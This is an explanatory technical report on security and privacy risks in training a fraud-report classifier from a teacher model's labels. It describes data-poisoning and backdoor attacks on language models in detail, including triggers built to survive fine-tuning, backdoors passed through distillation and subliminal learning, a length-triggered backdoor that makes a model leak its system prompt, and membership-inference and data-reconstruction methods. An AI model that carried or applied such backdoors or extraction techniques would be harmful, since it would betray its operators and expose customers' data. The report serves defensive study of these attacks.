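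The proposed explanation fits the simplified classifier. Suppose the weight $a$ responds to the shapes of the digits 0 to 4 and the weight $v$ responds to the patch. In the poisoned images the shapes and the patch always appear together, so training can produce the label "7" through either weight, and it relies mostly on $a$. The added images have the same shapes without the patch and are not labelled "7". Training on them lowers $a$, so the classifier has to rely on $v$ to label the poisoned images "7". The patch then also affects how it labels digits of other shapes.

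In a test on a language model with a fixed total of 30,000 examples, the attack's success rate peaked at 58.7% when 30% of the examples were poisoned and was zero when none or all of them were. Clean examples strengthened the attack most when they closely matched the poisoned ones in task and format, while unrelated instructions weakened it.

This difference also affects how to interpret Souly and colleagues' experiment on Llama. They increased the number of ordinary instructions but always kept the number of refusals equal to the number of poisoned examples. They therefore showed that unrelated clean data did not dilute the attack, but they did not test the effect of adding many more refusals. In the payments app, honest fraud reports correspond to the refusals, and the log contains plenty of them.

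Clean data can still sometimes help a defender. *Phantom Transfer* (2026) found that mixing enough trusted data into a poisoned fine-tuning set could weaken the attack. Training a poisoned model further on clean data also helped in several of Souly and colleagues' tests. When they put all the poisoned examples at the start of Llama's fine-tuning, about 100,000 clean examples reduced the attack's success to nearly zero. In Pythia's pretraining, the attack's success declined slowly, while near-trigger accuracy recovered quickly. Further clean training may therefore, for a while, leave a backdoor that is weaker but also harder to set off by accident.

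Examples that directly contradict the planted behaviour worked much faster. For the GPT-3.5-turbo models that had learned to switch to German, 100 German questions with English answers were enough to bring success below 30%. The payments app's equivalent would be correctly labelled fraud reports that mention the fake shop, but the company would need to know which shop to include.

Later training can strengthen a backdoor instead of weakening it. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) describes a more demanding behaviour, planted by poisoning 0.1% of a model's pretraining data. The behaviour was almost absent after pretraining but appeared far more often after fine-tuning, perhaps because the model first had to learn the skills it required.

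If the effect depends on the number of planted messages rather than their share, the payments app cannot protect itself by taking a larger random sample from the same log. Doubling the sample from 5,000 to 10,000 messages would keep the planted share at 2% but raise the number from about 100 to 200. Adding 5,000 trusted messages from another source would instead keep the number at 100 and halve the share. That would help against planted messages that look like ordinary fraud reports, because the trusted reports would outweigh them. It might do little against the fake shop, unless some trusted messages mention its name.

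## Faults inherited from the teacher and the base model

A classifier can have serious faults even if nobody plants a message in its training data. The payments app's developers get labels from a teacher and starting weights from a base model, and they know little about how other companies built either one. Customers can mislead the teacher with hidden instructions, but it also makes mistakes on its own. Somebody may also have tampered with the teacher or the base model before the developers chose it.

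### Mistakes that repeat

A tired annotator who sometimes clicks the wrong button makes errors on all kinds of messages, but a language model is more likely to make the same error on every message of a certain kind, because it interprets the prompt in much the same way each time. For a student model trained on these labels, how the errors are distributed can matter more than how many there are.

Suppose 1% of the app's messages are reports about fake landlords, which should all be labeled "fraud report". A careless teacher mislabels a random 20% of all messages, so its accuracy is 80%. A consistent teacher mislabels 80% of the landlord reports as "other" and labels everything else correctly, so its accuracy is 99.2%.

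Let $e$ be the share of texts of one kind that the teacher mislabels, and $n$ the number of such texts in the training set. The share of wrong labels among them varies around $e$ with a standard deviation of:

$$\sqrt{\frac{e(1-e)}{n}}$$

More data reduces this variation but doesn't change $e$. With enough examples, a student that relies only on these labels learns the right label if $e$ is below one half and the wrong one if $e$ is above one half. The table shows the chance that most of the landlord reports in the training set have the wrong label.

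| Messages in the training set | Landlord reports among them | Careless teacher | Consistent teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 5 | 6% | 94% |
| 5,000 | 50 | Less than 0.01% | More than 99.99% |

The less accurate teacher is therefore better for landlord reports, and collecting ten times as much data makes the student almost certain to learn the consistent teacher's mistake. This calculation is simplified, because a real student also learns from other fraud reports and might label some landlord reports correctly despite the training labels.

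In DSPy's tutorial, GPT-4o-mini consistently misunderstood some of the dataset's labels, and the student model trained on all its answers did no better.

### Providers that corrupt answers on purpose

A company that sells access to a language model could deliberately make some of its answers wrong to stop competitors from training their own models on them. *DistillGuard* (Jiang, 2026) tested this defence along with several others. Jiang writes that providers have explored such measures, but does not name one that has deliberately given customers wrong answers.

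The teacher, Qwen3-14B, answered 10,000 prompts about maths, programming and general tasks. For a random 5%, 15% or 30% of the prompts, Jiang told the teacher to write a plausible wrong answer and used it in place of the original. Jiang then trained a smaller model from the same family, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on these answers.

| Answers corrupted | Student's maths score | Student's programming score | Student's conversation score (out of 10) | Teacher's maths score for ordinary users |
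|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8% | 91.5% | 8.20 | 78.4% |
| 5% | 66.6% | 91.5% | 7.84 | about 75% |
| 15% | 65.6% | 89.0% | 7.75 | about 68% |
| 30% | 66.6% | 93.9% | 7.63 | about 60% |

Corrupting 30% of the answers lowered maths accuracy by about one point for the student and about 18 points for ordinary users. The case of the careless teacher would lead us to expect this, since the wrong answers fell on random prompts and were always in the minority. But the student was already a capable model, so some of its resilience may come from its earlier training. Jiang also tested only one pair of models and no classification task.

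Corrupted answers would also harm legitimate customers because, as Jiang points out, the provider cannot tell a request made for copying from an ordinary one. If a provider corrupted 5% of the payments app's labels at random, 950 of the 19,000 "other" messages each month would go to the fraud desk, and 50 of the 1,000 fraud reports would not. Half of the messages reaching the fraud desk would then be false alarms. A student trained on those labels might do better than the prompted classifier it replaced, because a 5% error rate on each kind of message is far below one half. If the provider instead corrupted answers on one subject, the student would learn those errors, just as it would learn the consistent teacher's errors.

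Removing the teacher's reasoning and returning just the final answer was the only defence that greatly reduced the student's ability in any subject. The student's maths score fell to 31.4%, but the teacher's own score for ordinary users fell to 12.6%. This defence would not stop anyone from copying a classifier, because the student can be trained on the labels alone.

### A poisoned teacher

An attacker can also corrupt the student by poisoning its teacher's training data. In *Cascading Adversarial Bias from Injection to Distillation in Language Models*, Chaudhari, Hayes and colleagues (2025) imagine an attacker who bribes some of the contractors who write a teacher's training examples. The attacker has no access to the training process and does not know the design of either model.

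In the main experiment, the researchers fine-tuned the teacher, Gemma2-9B, on 10,000 examples from 20 tasks. Only 25 of these examples were poisoned. They were accurate summaries of product reviews, with an added recommendation for an invented shop called Gibble. To make the advertising hard to notice, the researchers had one language model write the summaries and revise them until a second model gave them a low score for apparent bias. The student, Gemma2-2B, then trained on the teacher's answers to 5,000 other requests.

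The teacher advertised Gibble in 69.4% of its review summaries, and the student did in 76.9%. Neither advertised it on other tasks, and both scored about as well as unpoisoned models on a general-knowledge test. The researchers also tried other pairs of models.

| Teacher | Student | Teacher's summaries with the advert | Student's summaries with the advert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-9B | Gemma2-2B | 69.4% | 76.9% |
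| Qwen2-14B | Qwen2-7B | 93.2% | 95.6% |
| Qwen2-14B | Gemma2-2B | 93.2% | 97.2% |
| Gemma2-9B | Qwen2-7B | 55.6% | 74.6% |

The increase in the first row is no larger than the variation between its three runs, but the student advertised more often than its teacher in every pair. The increase was much clearer in a second version of the attack, which spread 50 poisoned examples over many tasks. On tasks that neither model had trained on, the teacher inserted the advert 5.6% of the time and the student 33.4%.

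Chaudhari and colleagues checked whether common filters would have caught the poisoned examples before they reached the teacher. A perplexity filter flags unnatural text, but the poisoned answers seemed more natural than ordinary ones, with an average perplexity of 7.8 against 14.1. Three detectors for toxic or prejudiced language did not expose them either. When the researchers asked Qwen2-32B to rate each example for bias from 1 to 10, it gave poisoned and clean examples similar scores. The payments app's developers could not have used any of these filters at that stage, because they never have access to the teacher's training data.

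These results apply only partly to classification. Chaudhari and colleagues say they did not aim to cause wrong labels, and a classifier with two labels cannot output an advert. The nearest equivalent would be a teacher that labels complaints about Gibble "other". A student classifier could easily exaggerate such a bias, because it always picks the more likely label. If the teacher mislabelled 69% of those complaints, a student that learned this rate would mislabel all of them.

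However, the student would need enough examples to learn from. In the experiment, most of the teacher's review summaries contained the advert. But if only 12 of the payments app's 20,000 messages mention the shop, a random sample of 5,000 will contain about three of them. The spread to new tasks cannot happen in a model that does only one task.

A backdoor in the teacher is less likely to reach the student, because the student's training texts may never activate it. In *Pay Attention to the Triggers* (De Muri, Vero and colleagues, 2025), six teachers had backdoors that made them answer harmful requests. The researchers trained students on the teachers' probabilities for ordinary instructions, only about 1% of which contained the triggers. No student complied with more than 5.7% of harmful requests containing the trigger. Similarly, in Jha and colleagues' image experiment, a teacher's backdoor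 barely affected its student.

De Muri and colleagues then designed a backdoor that does pass to students. Its trigger is several common words that rarely appear together. Each word alone slightly raises the teacher's probability of the harmful behaviour, and the student learns these small increases from many ordinary texts. When all the words appeared together, the attack worked on students up to about 60% of the time.

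The payments app's log contains only the teacher's chosen labels, so a rise in the probability of "other" from 2% to 6% would not appear in it. Training on the teacher's full probabilities gives the student more information but also exposes it to such shifts. De Muri and colleagues also cite work from 2024 in which a backdoor passed from teacher to student in text classification, though the attacker knew which data the student would train on.

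### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Someone reading the right training examples could in principle have found the faults described so far. *Subliminal Learning* (Cloud, Le and colleagues, 2025) reported that a student can also pick up a teacher's traits from data that seems unrelated to them. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. Researchers tell the teacher in a prompt that it loves cats, then have it continue lists of random three-digit numbers. They discard any answer that contains anything else. They then train the student on the numbers without the cat prompt, and it names cats as its favourite animal more often than before.

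Cloud and colleagues found this effect mainly when the teacher and student came from the same base model, and offered a mathematical reason. In simplified form, let the student start at weights $\theta_0$ and the teacher be at $\theta_0 + \Delta$, where $\Delta$ is the small change that gave the teacher its trait. Let $J$ describe how the outputs on a training text change when the weights change. If the student takes one step of size $\eta$ towards matching the teacher's outputs, with a squared-error loss, its weights change by:

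$$\delta = \eta\, J^{\top} J \Delta, \qquad \text{so that} \qquad \delta^{\top}\Delta = \eta\,\lVert J\Delta\rVert^2 \ge 0$$

The student's change never points away from the teacher's, whatever the text is about, so learning to imitate the teacher's numbers tends to move the student towards the trait as well. If the two models started from different weights, the two $J$s would be different matrices, and the result would no longer be guaranteed.

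Later experiments suggest that a shared base model makes the effect much stronger but is not necessary. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) trained many small students on numbers generated by a teacher that preferred a particular animal. A run passed if the student preferred that animal more strongly than every comparable student trained on an ordinary model's numbers. When the teacher and student were the same model, 97% of runs passed, and the median increase among them was 35 percentage points. With different starting weights and a different order of pretraining data, 19% passed, with a median increase of 0.8 points. Between two different model designs, 14% passed, with a median increase of 2.5 points.

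*Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) found a similar gap with larger models. After training on a million number sequences from a Qwen model with a preference for cats, a Qwen student named cats in 57 to 80% of its answers, while a Llama student did so in only a few per cent.

Researchers also disagree about how fragile the effect is. Nief and colleagues attribute it to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that uses less computation because it freezes the original weights and trains a small number of added ones. In their tests, the effect disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the prompt. A student that learned a preference for wolves named them 50.4% of the time with the system prompt used in training and 12.9% with an empty one, compared with 8.9% before training. Tang and colleagues did find the effect after training all the weights, though in a much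 smaller model.

Studies also disagree about what carries the trait. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) cites evidence that shuffling the numbers destroys the signal. Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's numbers with random ones that matched them only in how often each number appeared. Students based on the small Pythia models kept 40 to 92% of the effect, while those based on OLMo, another model family, kept only 5 to 36%.

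A student can inherit a backdoor from its teacher as well as a harmless trait such as a liking for cats. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) trained a teacher to answer in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name. They then trained a student on number sequences from the teacher that contained no names or French. The student later answered in French to 23.5% of prompts with women's names and to none with men's names. It had the same base model as the teacher and learned from the teacher's 32 most likely tokens at each step. When the student learned only from the tokens the teacher wrote, the researchers needed 4.5 million sequences instead of 90,000.

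### Whether class labels could carry a trait

The teacher has far fewer choices when it picks a label than when it writes a list of numbers. With fraud reports making up 5% of the messages, each of the payments app's labels carries about 0.29 bits of information on average, and all 5,000 carry about 1,400 bits, as much as 180 characters of text. The messages determine most of the labels, so the teacher's other traits could only influence borderline cases.

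The original work on subliminal learning included a classifier that recognised handwritten digits. *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026) explains that the teacher had extra outputs with no assigned meaning. A student with the same starting weights learned to match only those outputs on artificial images. It then recognised real digits far better than chance, without training on any digits or labels. But the extra outputs were precise numerical scores, which contain far more information than the name of a class.

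Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels*, came closer to testing bare labels. Their student, Qwen 2.5 7B, wrote five number sequences for each prompt. A second copy acted as a judge, and the researchers compared the probability it gave each sequence with and without a prompt saying that it loved a certain animal. They marked the sequence whose probability this prompt raised most as preferred and the one it raised least as rejected, then trained the student on those choices.

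Compared with a control model, the trained student gave the judge's favorite animal a higher probability on multiple-choice questions 80% of the time for cats and 96% for lions, but only 44% for pandas. When the researchers swapped the preferred and rejected answers, the figures fell to 2%, 4% and 28%. At least for cats and lions, the judge's choices alone were enough to pass its preference to the student.

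The result did not hold when the judge only had to say which of two sequences it preferred, a task closer to what a labelling teacher does. For all three animals, students trained on the judge's choices showed the preference less often than students trained on the reversed choices. Judges that had been trained to prefer the animal gave mixed results.

The choice of training examples can also pass a trait to a student. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) describes a method that searches an existing collection of preferred and rejected answers for pairs that favour a chosen trait. The selected pairs look unrelated to the trait, but training on them passed on flattery and other bad behaviour, even to students with different base models. These students learned from whole answers, so the result is weak evidence about training on single labels.

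None of these studies trained an ordinary text classifier on a teacher's class labels. If the payments app's student is a BERT model and its teacher is a large generative model, subliminal learning is unlikely because they have different base models and the student receives only labels from the teacher. The student could also express a trait only through the labels it outputs. The risk is more plausible when the student is a smaller model from the teacher's own family and trains on the teacher's probabilities or written reasoning. Jha and colleagues' FLIP attack plants a backdoor through labels alone, but the attacker must carefully calculate which labels to change.

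### Backdoors already in the base model

A company can check every label and still start from a tampered base model. Somebody may have planted a backdoor in the weights before publishing them, and fine-tuning on clean data may not remove it. In the simplified classifier from earlier, clean messages without the trigger never change the trigger's weight. In a real model, the trigger shares weights with ordinary language, so fine-tuning can weaken the backdoor by accident.

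Attacks that alter a model's weights directly, instead of poisoning its data, date back to at least 2020. *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (Cui, Han and colleagues, 2025) lists work by Kurita, Michel and Neubig from that year among them. Cui and colleagues found that common attacks lost 50 to 70% of their effectiveness after several rounds of clean fine-tuning, and they looked for a way to prevent that loss.

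Their method, P-Trojan, chooses the trigger so that learning the honest task also reinforces the backdoor. Let $G_c$ be the average direction in which the honest examples push the model's internal representation of the text, and $G_b$ the average direction for the poisoned ones. The attacker searches for the trigger that maximises the similarity between them:

$$\cos(G_b, G_c) = \frac{G_b^{\top} G_c}{\lVert G_b\rVert\,\lVert G_c\rVert}$$

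A value of 1 means the two directions are the same, and 0 means they are unrelated. The researchers tested the method on SST-2, a dataset for sorting film-review sentences into positive and negative. An ordinary trigger had a similarity of 0.20, and its success rate fell from 100% to 70% after fine-tuning on clean SST-2 examples. The optimised trigger had a similarity of 0.60 and still worked every time.

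This attacker knew which task to target but had no control over the later fine-tuning. Sentiment is an easy task to guess because many companies classify it, but the payments app's own definition of a fraud report would be harder to guess. The attacker may not need an exact guess, since Cui and colleagues cite earlier work in which a backdoor planted in one classification task could survive fine-tuning on another.

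*MetaBackdoor* provides a further example. Its authors planted a backdoor that made a model reveal its system prompt when the input reached a certain length, then fine-tuned the model to sort news stories. The backdoor still worked about 40% of the time. The model classified 91.55% of stories correctly, against 91.68% for one built on a clean base, so its accuracy gave almost no sign of the problem. (An attacker can also alter a base model to capture private training data.)

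These experiments used generative models, which write their labels as words learned in pretraining. A BERT-style classifier gets a new output layer with random starting weights, so an attacker cannot tie a trigger directly to the label "other". The attacker could instead make the model represent the trigger like a word that usually appears in harmless messages, such as "delivery", so that the company's own training connects the trigger with that label.

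It is still unclear how much clean fine-tuning a team needs to remove a backdoor. *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (2026) lists clean fine-tuning as a lightweight remedy but also cites cases in which backdoors survived later training, including safety training. Souly and colleagues nearly eliminated one backdoor with about 100,000 clean examples, 20 times as many as the payments app has. Repeated retraining may not add up to that amount. A team that starts each new version from the original base model, as Pioneer's agent does, restores any backdoor that the previous round of training weakened.

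## How customers' data can leak from the logs and the trained model

The message about the missing £240 could harm its sender even if every model in the pipeline labels it correctly. Suppose the customer signed it with her name and phone number. By the time the payments app has a trained classifier, the company and its suppliers may hold several copies of the message, and the classifier's weights may contain traces of it.

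### One message and its copies

The table follows the message through the pipeline. A *checkpoint* is a saved copy of the model's weights.

| Copy | What it contains | Who can read it | What deletion requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request log | The full prompt, the message, the label, the time and the caller's identity | Staff and programs with access to the storage | Removing the record and its backups |
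| Exported training file | The message and its label | Anyone who received the file | Finding every export and searching its text |
| Training platform | The uploaded file, perhaps with synthetic variants | The provider's systems, some of its staff and anyone with the right key | Deleting the dataset and waiting for the provider's backups to expire |
| Checkpoint | Weights that the message helped to set | Anyone who can download the weights | Retraining without the message and deleting the old versions |
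| Test report | Messages the classifier got wrong, often in full | Everyone who receives the report | Searching documents, emails and chats by hand |

The log record is the easiest copy to find because it has a time and an identifier. The training file often has neither, because the developer keeps only the message and the label from each record. To remove one customer's messages, the team then has to search the text, and a search for her phone number would miss any message that doesn't include it. Keeping the log's record number in a separate column of every export would solve this.

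Some services make the search harder. On Azure, the team could not open the training file to check for her message, and one of Bedrock's synthetic prompts could repeat the details of her story in other words. Copies of messages in the test report are also easy to overlook. Developers quote misclassified messages there and send the report to managers who have no access to the log.

A training job may be able to read more than the file it needs. *Cloud Cybersecurity Research*, by Unit 42 at the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes such a flaw in Vertex AI, Google's service for training and hosting models. Custom jobs ran under an identity that could, by default, access every dataset stored in the customer's project. The researchers used that identity to list and read the data.

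Nobody can delete a single message from a checkpoint, because training spreads its influence over many weights. The reliable method is to train again without it. The payments app samples a quarter of its log, so each deletion request has a 25% chance of concerning a message in the training set. If $d$ customers each ask the company to delete one message, the chance that at least one request affects the model is:

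$$1 - \left(\tfrac{3}{4}\right)^{d}$$

With ten requests in a month, it is 94%. A company that takes such requests seriously would therefore have to retrain almost every month. In *Machine Unlearning*, Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2021) proposed reducing the amount of retraining by splitting the training data into separate parts, training a model on each part and combining the models' answers, so that a deletion affects only one model. With 5,000 examples and a training job of a few hours at most, the payments app could retrain the whole model instead. Deciding what to do with old versions is harder, because every checkpoint the team keeps as a fallback is still influenced by the deleted messages.

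### The two incidents at Fireworks AI

Fireworks AI, a company that runs and trains open models for more than 10,000 customers, disclosed two break-ins in autumn 2026. *Fireworks AI Breach* (David, 2026) compares its two bulletins. On 6 October, Fireworks found that somebody was using its internal credentials without permission. In a limited number of accounts, the intruder had reached the environment variables of evaluation jobs, which are settings where customers store passwords and access keys. In its first bulletin, Fireworks reported no evidence of access to customers' models, datasets, training data or inference traffic (the live requests and answers).

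Fireworks reported more serious damage in its update of 9 November, after an investigation with Unit 42. It said that the attacker had obtained account and billing information and, for a limited set of accounts, had also accessed secrets, datasets and incomplete model weights. It also disclosed a second incident. On 24 October, an intruder used a breach at a cloud provider to get into Fireworks' development machines and run a program that, in the company's words, "led to additional customer data impact" (quoted in Greig, 2026, *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*).

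The word "datasets" covers more than training data, so the update does not show that the attackers took customers' training examples. Fireworks has not said how the attackers first obtained its credentials.

Notion, which makes software for notes and documents, used Fireworks for work similar to the payments app's. Notion told customers that it had used Fireworks "for classification jobs", which sorted people's requests to its AI assistant so that employers could see how their staff used the assistant. Arghire (2026) reports in *Notion Customer Data Compromised in Fireworks AI Hack* that the attackers obtained transcripts of conversations with the assistant from fewer than 1% of Notion's workspaces.

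It took Notion several days to learn what the attackers had reached. According to UA.News' *Notion Confirms Leak of User Correspondence Due to Fireworks AI Hack*, Fireworks notified Notion on 2 November, and Notion's developers at first believed the incident affected only synthetic test data. Notion deleted its files from Fireworks the next day, but the theft had already happened. On 6 November, Fireworks warned that the attackers might have obtained real customer records, and Notion did not have a confirmed list until 8 November. A record of every dataset on the platform, including whether it contained real messages, would have helped.

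A promise not to keep data might not have prevented this. According to *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报* (杨, 2026), Fireworks says that its inference service and one of its training products store no customer data by default, and that it has no evidence of leaked prompts or answers from live traffic. But a platform must store files that customers upload for a batch job or training run, at least until the job ends. Fireworks temporarily disabled self-service dataset uploads and downloads.

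An attacker stole driver's licence data from Uber. David reports that the attacker used valid credentials belonging to Fireworks, a vendor, to read a cloud environment that Uber had built for it, and that Uber's alerts never went off. Uber told Whittaker only that Fireworks "had access to some Uber data" and did not say what the data was for (*Uber confirms hackers stole thousands of drivers’ license information in data breach*). Gil counts at least 7,870 affected people in notices from three states (*Hackers Stole Thousands of Uber Drivers’ Data Through an AI Startup*). The Russian business outlet Инк puts the total at nearly 150,000 but gives no source.

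Fireworks blames a criminal group that sells stolen access to language models. If that is right, customers' data may not have been the main target. According to Infobae's *Una ola de ciberataques afecta a plataformas de inteligencia artificial* (2026), the security company Wiz counted at least 14 AI development platforms that reported incidents between October and early November, but Wiz found too little evidence to attribute them all to one group.

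### Was this message in the training set?

An attacker without access to the log or the training platform may still be able to use the finished classifier to work out whether a particular message was in the training set. This is called membership inference, and it relies on training having raised the model's confidence in the listed label for each training example. A simple attack that guesses every message with a very high score was in the training set works badly, because an obvious fraud report gets a high score whether or not the model trained on it.

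Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2022), in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, correct for this by measuring how difficult each example is. The attacker trains many reference models on similar data, half of them with the example and half without, and records the probability $p$ that each gives to the correct label. The attacker converts each probability to log-odds, which spread out values close to one:

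$$\phi(p) = \log\frac{p}{1-p}$$

The attacker then calculates how much better the released model's value fits the models trained with the example than those trained without it:

$$\Lambda = \frac{\mathcal{N}(\phi;\,\mu_{\text{in}},\sigma_{\text{in}}^2)}{\mathcal{N}(\phi;\,\mu_{\text{out}},\sigma_{\text{out}}^2)}$$

Here $\mathcal{N}$ is the height of a bell curve with each group's mean and standard deviation. The table applies the method to two messages, using invented probabilities and a standard deviation of 0.8 for both groups.

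| | "Someone stole my card and spent £900" | "The flat I paid a deposit on doesn't exist" |
|---|---|---|
| Typical probability of "fraud report" without the message in training | 99.5% | 40% |
| Typical probability with it | 99.7% | 90% |
| Probability from the released classifier | 99.6% | 85% |
| Likelihood ratio $\Lambda$ | 0.97 | 30 |
| Chance that the message was in the training set | About 25% | 91% |

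The last row starts from the 25% chance that random sampling selects any given message. The attacker learns almost nothing from the classifier's answer about the stolen card, although its confidence is higher than for the flat. The message about the flat is easier to identify as training data because few others resemble it, so the model learned that kind of fraud largely from this one example. Customers with unusual problems are therefore more exposed than customers with common ones.

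An attacker must already have the exact text to run this attack, so it can reveal only that the company trained on that text. That may matter little for the payments app, but if a clinic trained a classifier on messages from patients with one disease, learning that a person's message was in the training data would reveal their diagnosis.

If the app returned only labels and hid the probabilities, attackers could still test whether a message was in the training data. *Label-Only Membership Inference Attacks* (Choquette-Choo, Tramèr and colleagues, 2021) describes attacks that ask a classifier to label many slightly altered versions of an example. The label tended to stay the same through more alterations if the model had trained on the original, and the attacks did about as well as those that used confidence scores. In the payments app, each altered version would be another message to the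 fraud desk, so limiting how many messages each customer can send would make the attack slow and conspicuous.

Results for large language models may understate the risk to a fine-tuned classifier. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, pretrained many reference models of up to a billion parameters. Their membership inference attack did better than guessing, but in realistic conditions its AUC stayed below 0.7. AUC is the chance that the attack rates a random training text as more likely to be in the training data than a random text from outside it, and guessing gives 0.5. Pretraining typically goes through billions of words only once or a few times. The payments app's training software might go through the same 5,000 messages three or more times, which gives the model more opportunity to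 memorise them.

### Reconstructing text from a classifier

Reconstruction is more ambitious, because the attacker wants words that they do not already have. A classifier does not write text, but someone who knows part of a message can try different endings and see which one the classifier scores most highly. If $x$ is the known part, $y$ the label and $S$ the set of possible endings, the guess is:

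$$\hat{s} = \arg\max_{s \in S}\; p_\theta(y \mid x, s)$$

Elmahdy, Inan and Sim (2022) tested this idea in *Privacy Leakage in Text Classification*. They planted test strings in the training data and recovered some of the missing words from the probability of the class label alone.

In *Canary Extraction in Natural Language Understanding Models*, Parikh, Dupuy and Gupta (2022) attacked models that interpret requests to digital assistants. They also planted strings, gave the attacker the harmless opening words and tried to recover the rest. In the best configuration, the attack recovered a four-digit code with a probability of 0.5, compared with 0.0001 for a random guess. But this attacker had the model's weights, and so could calculate which changes to the unknown words would raise the label's probability. Combining defences eliminated the risk in their experiments.

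In such attacks, the ending with the highest score may be nonsense that happens to resemble the class. Elmahdy and Salem (2023), in *Deconstructing Classifiers*, reduced this problem with an attack called Mix And Match. It uses the language model underneath the classifier to propose plausible next words, then uses the classification layer to discard candidates that fit the label badly. It repeats these two steps to build a text word by word. The attack worked on random planted strings and on more natural ones. A thief with a copy of the classifier could run the attack, but a customer who sees only which desk replies could not.

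Label-only access makes reconstruction difficult because each answer reveals so little. A four-digit code has 10,000 possible values, or roughly 13.3 bits of information, and an answer with two possible labels gives at most one bit. An attacker would need 14 questions even if each one split the remaining codes in half. In practice, changing the digits in a fraud report would hardly ever change its label, so most questions would reveal nothing. Exact scores give the attacker far more information. If the true code scored 0.9712 and the others about 0.9698, the difference would be visible to four decimal places but would disappear if the app rounded to two.

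These experiments mostly concern strings that researchers planted, and a customer's phone number that appears once among 5,000 messages is probably harder to recover. *Embeddings* are a greater concern. They are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning, and teams often store them to find similar messages. In *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*, Morris, Kuleshov and colleagues (2023) recovered 92% of 32-token texts exactly from their embeddings. A stored embedding of the £240 message is almost another copy of it and should have the same protection.

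### Students that write out their reasoning

How much a generative student memorises depends partly on which tokens count towards the training loss. For a message $x$ with tokens $x_1, x_2, \ldots$ and a label $y$, the loss can take this form:

$$L = -\lambda \sum_{t} \log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t}) \;-\; \log p_\theta(y \mid x)$$

Training rewards the student only for predicting the correct label when $\lambda = 0$, but when $\lambda = 1$ it also rewards the student for predicting the customer's words, including her name and phone number. Some training software includes the input text in the loss by default. A classifier does not need to predict its inputs, so the developer should check this setting.

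Training on reasoning has a similar effect even with $\lambda = 0$. In DSPy's tutorial, the student learns to write an explanation before each label. For the £240 message, the teacher might explain that Priya Shah lost £240 after a call from someone posing as her bank, and the student would then be trained to produce those details. The explanation also adds another copy of the details to the log, and a tool that removes names only from the message field would miss her name there.

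*Leaky Thoughts* (Green, Gubri et al., 2025) found that the reasoning of models acting as personal assistants often contained sensitive user data. This data sometimes appeared in the final answer, and prompt injections could extract it. The study examined data in the models' context, not memorised training examples, so it does not measure how much more a reasoning student would disclose about its training set. It does show that hiding the reasoning from users is an unreliable defence.

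A student that outputs only a label gives an attacker much less information. The payments app can send a message to the right desk without an explanation. If staff want explanations, a general model that has not been trained on customers' messages could write them on request.

### Why distillation does not protect the data

In the payments app, the student trains on customers' messages. People sometimes recommend distillation for privacy because a student never sees the data its teacher trained on, but that reason does not apply here.

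The argument could apply if the company trained a classifier on customers' messages, used it to label public texts, and released only a second classifier trained on those texts. In *Students Parrot Their Teachers*, Jagielski, Nasr and colleagues (2023) tested whether such an arrangement protects the first model's training data. They ran membership inference attacks on the second models, called students, and found that distillation alone gave only limited privacy.

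The attacks could succeed even if the teacher had never labelled any of its own training examples. Suppose the message about the non-existent flat is in the private set and raises the teacher's probability of "fraud report" for that kind of complaint from 40% to 90%. The teacher will then label public complaints about fake flats differently, and the student will learn that difference, which an attacker can look for in the student's answers. Jagielski and colleagues found that their attacks worked best when the teacher's and the student's data were similar, or when the attacker could poison the teacher's data.

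The same thing can happen when a company retrains on its own classifier's answers. If this month's classifier was trained on the flat message and then labels next month's log, the message can influence the next version even after the company has deleted it from every file.

### How poisoning can expose other customers' messages

The attackers in earlier sections planted examples to change labels. *Truth Serum*, by Tramèr, Shokri and colleagues (2022), shows that planted examples can also make a model leak more about other people's data. To find out whether a particular text is in the training set, the attacker plants copies of it with the wrong label.

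The message about the stolen card was safe in the table above because the classifier gave it almost the same score whether or not it was in the training data. Suppose an attacker gets eight copies labelled "other" into the training set. If the real message is also there, the training data contains that text nine times, once with the correct label. On those examples alone, the loss is lowest when the classifier gives "fraud report" a probability of 1/9, or 11%. If the real message is absent, every copy is labelled "other" and the best probability is zero. The gap between the two cases has grown from 0.2 percentage points to 11. A real classifier would also learn from other fraud reports, so both probabilities would be higher, but the planted copies still remove much of the protection the message had from resembling those reports.

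Tramèr and colleagues used CIFAR-10, a set of small images, to measure the effect of poisoning. When the attack was set to wrongly flag one in 1,000 images from outside the training set, it identified 7% of the training images without poisoning and 59% with eight poisoned copies of each target. Poisoning also made it easier to infer missing details and to extract text from language models.

In the payments app, an attacker would need to send about 32 copies to get eight into the sample, and get them mislabelled, perhaps through the customer corrections described earlier. The attacker would also need to know the text of the message, or have a short list of possibilities. That restricts the attack to someone with a particular interest in one customer.

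### Base models that capture training data

An attacker who publishes a base model can alter its weights so that fine-tuning stores individual training examples in them, even if the attacker doesn't know any customer's message in advance. In *Privacy Backdoors*, Feng and Tramèr (2024) did this to image models and to BERT, the kind of model the payments app might use.

The trap relies on how training changes a single unit of a neural network. Suppose a unit receives a list of numbers $x$ that represents part of a message, and computes $w \cdot x + b$. If the result is positive, the unit passes it on, and otherwise it outputs zero and training leaves it alone. When the unit is active, one step of ordinary gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$ changes its weights by:

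$$\Delta w = -\eta\, g\, x, \qquad \Delta b = -\eta\, g, \qquad \text{so that} \qquad x = \frac{\Delta w}{\Delta b}$$

The number $g$ measures how strongly the loss depends on the unit's output. Anyone who has the weights from before and after this step can divide one change by the other to recover $x$, then look up which words it represents. The attacker does not need to know $g$ or $\eta$, because both cancel out in the division.

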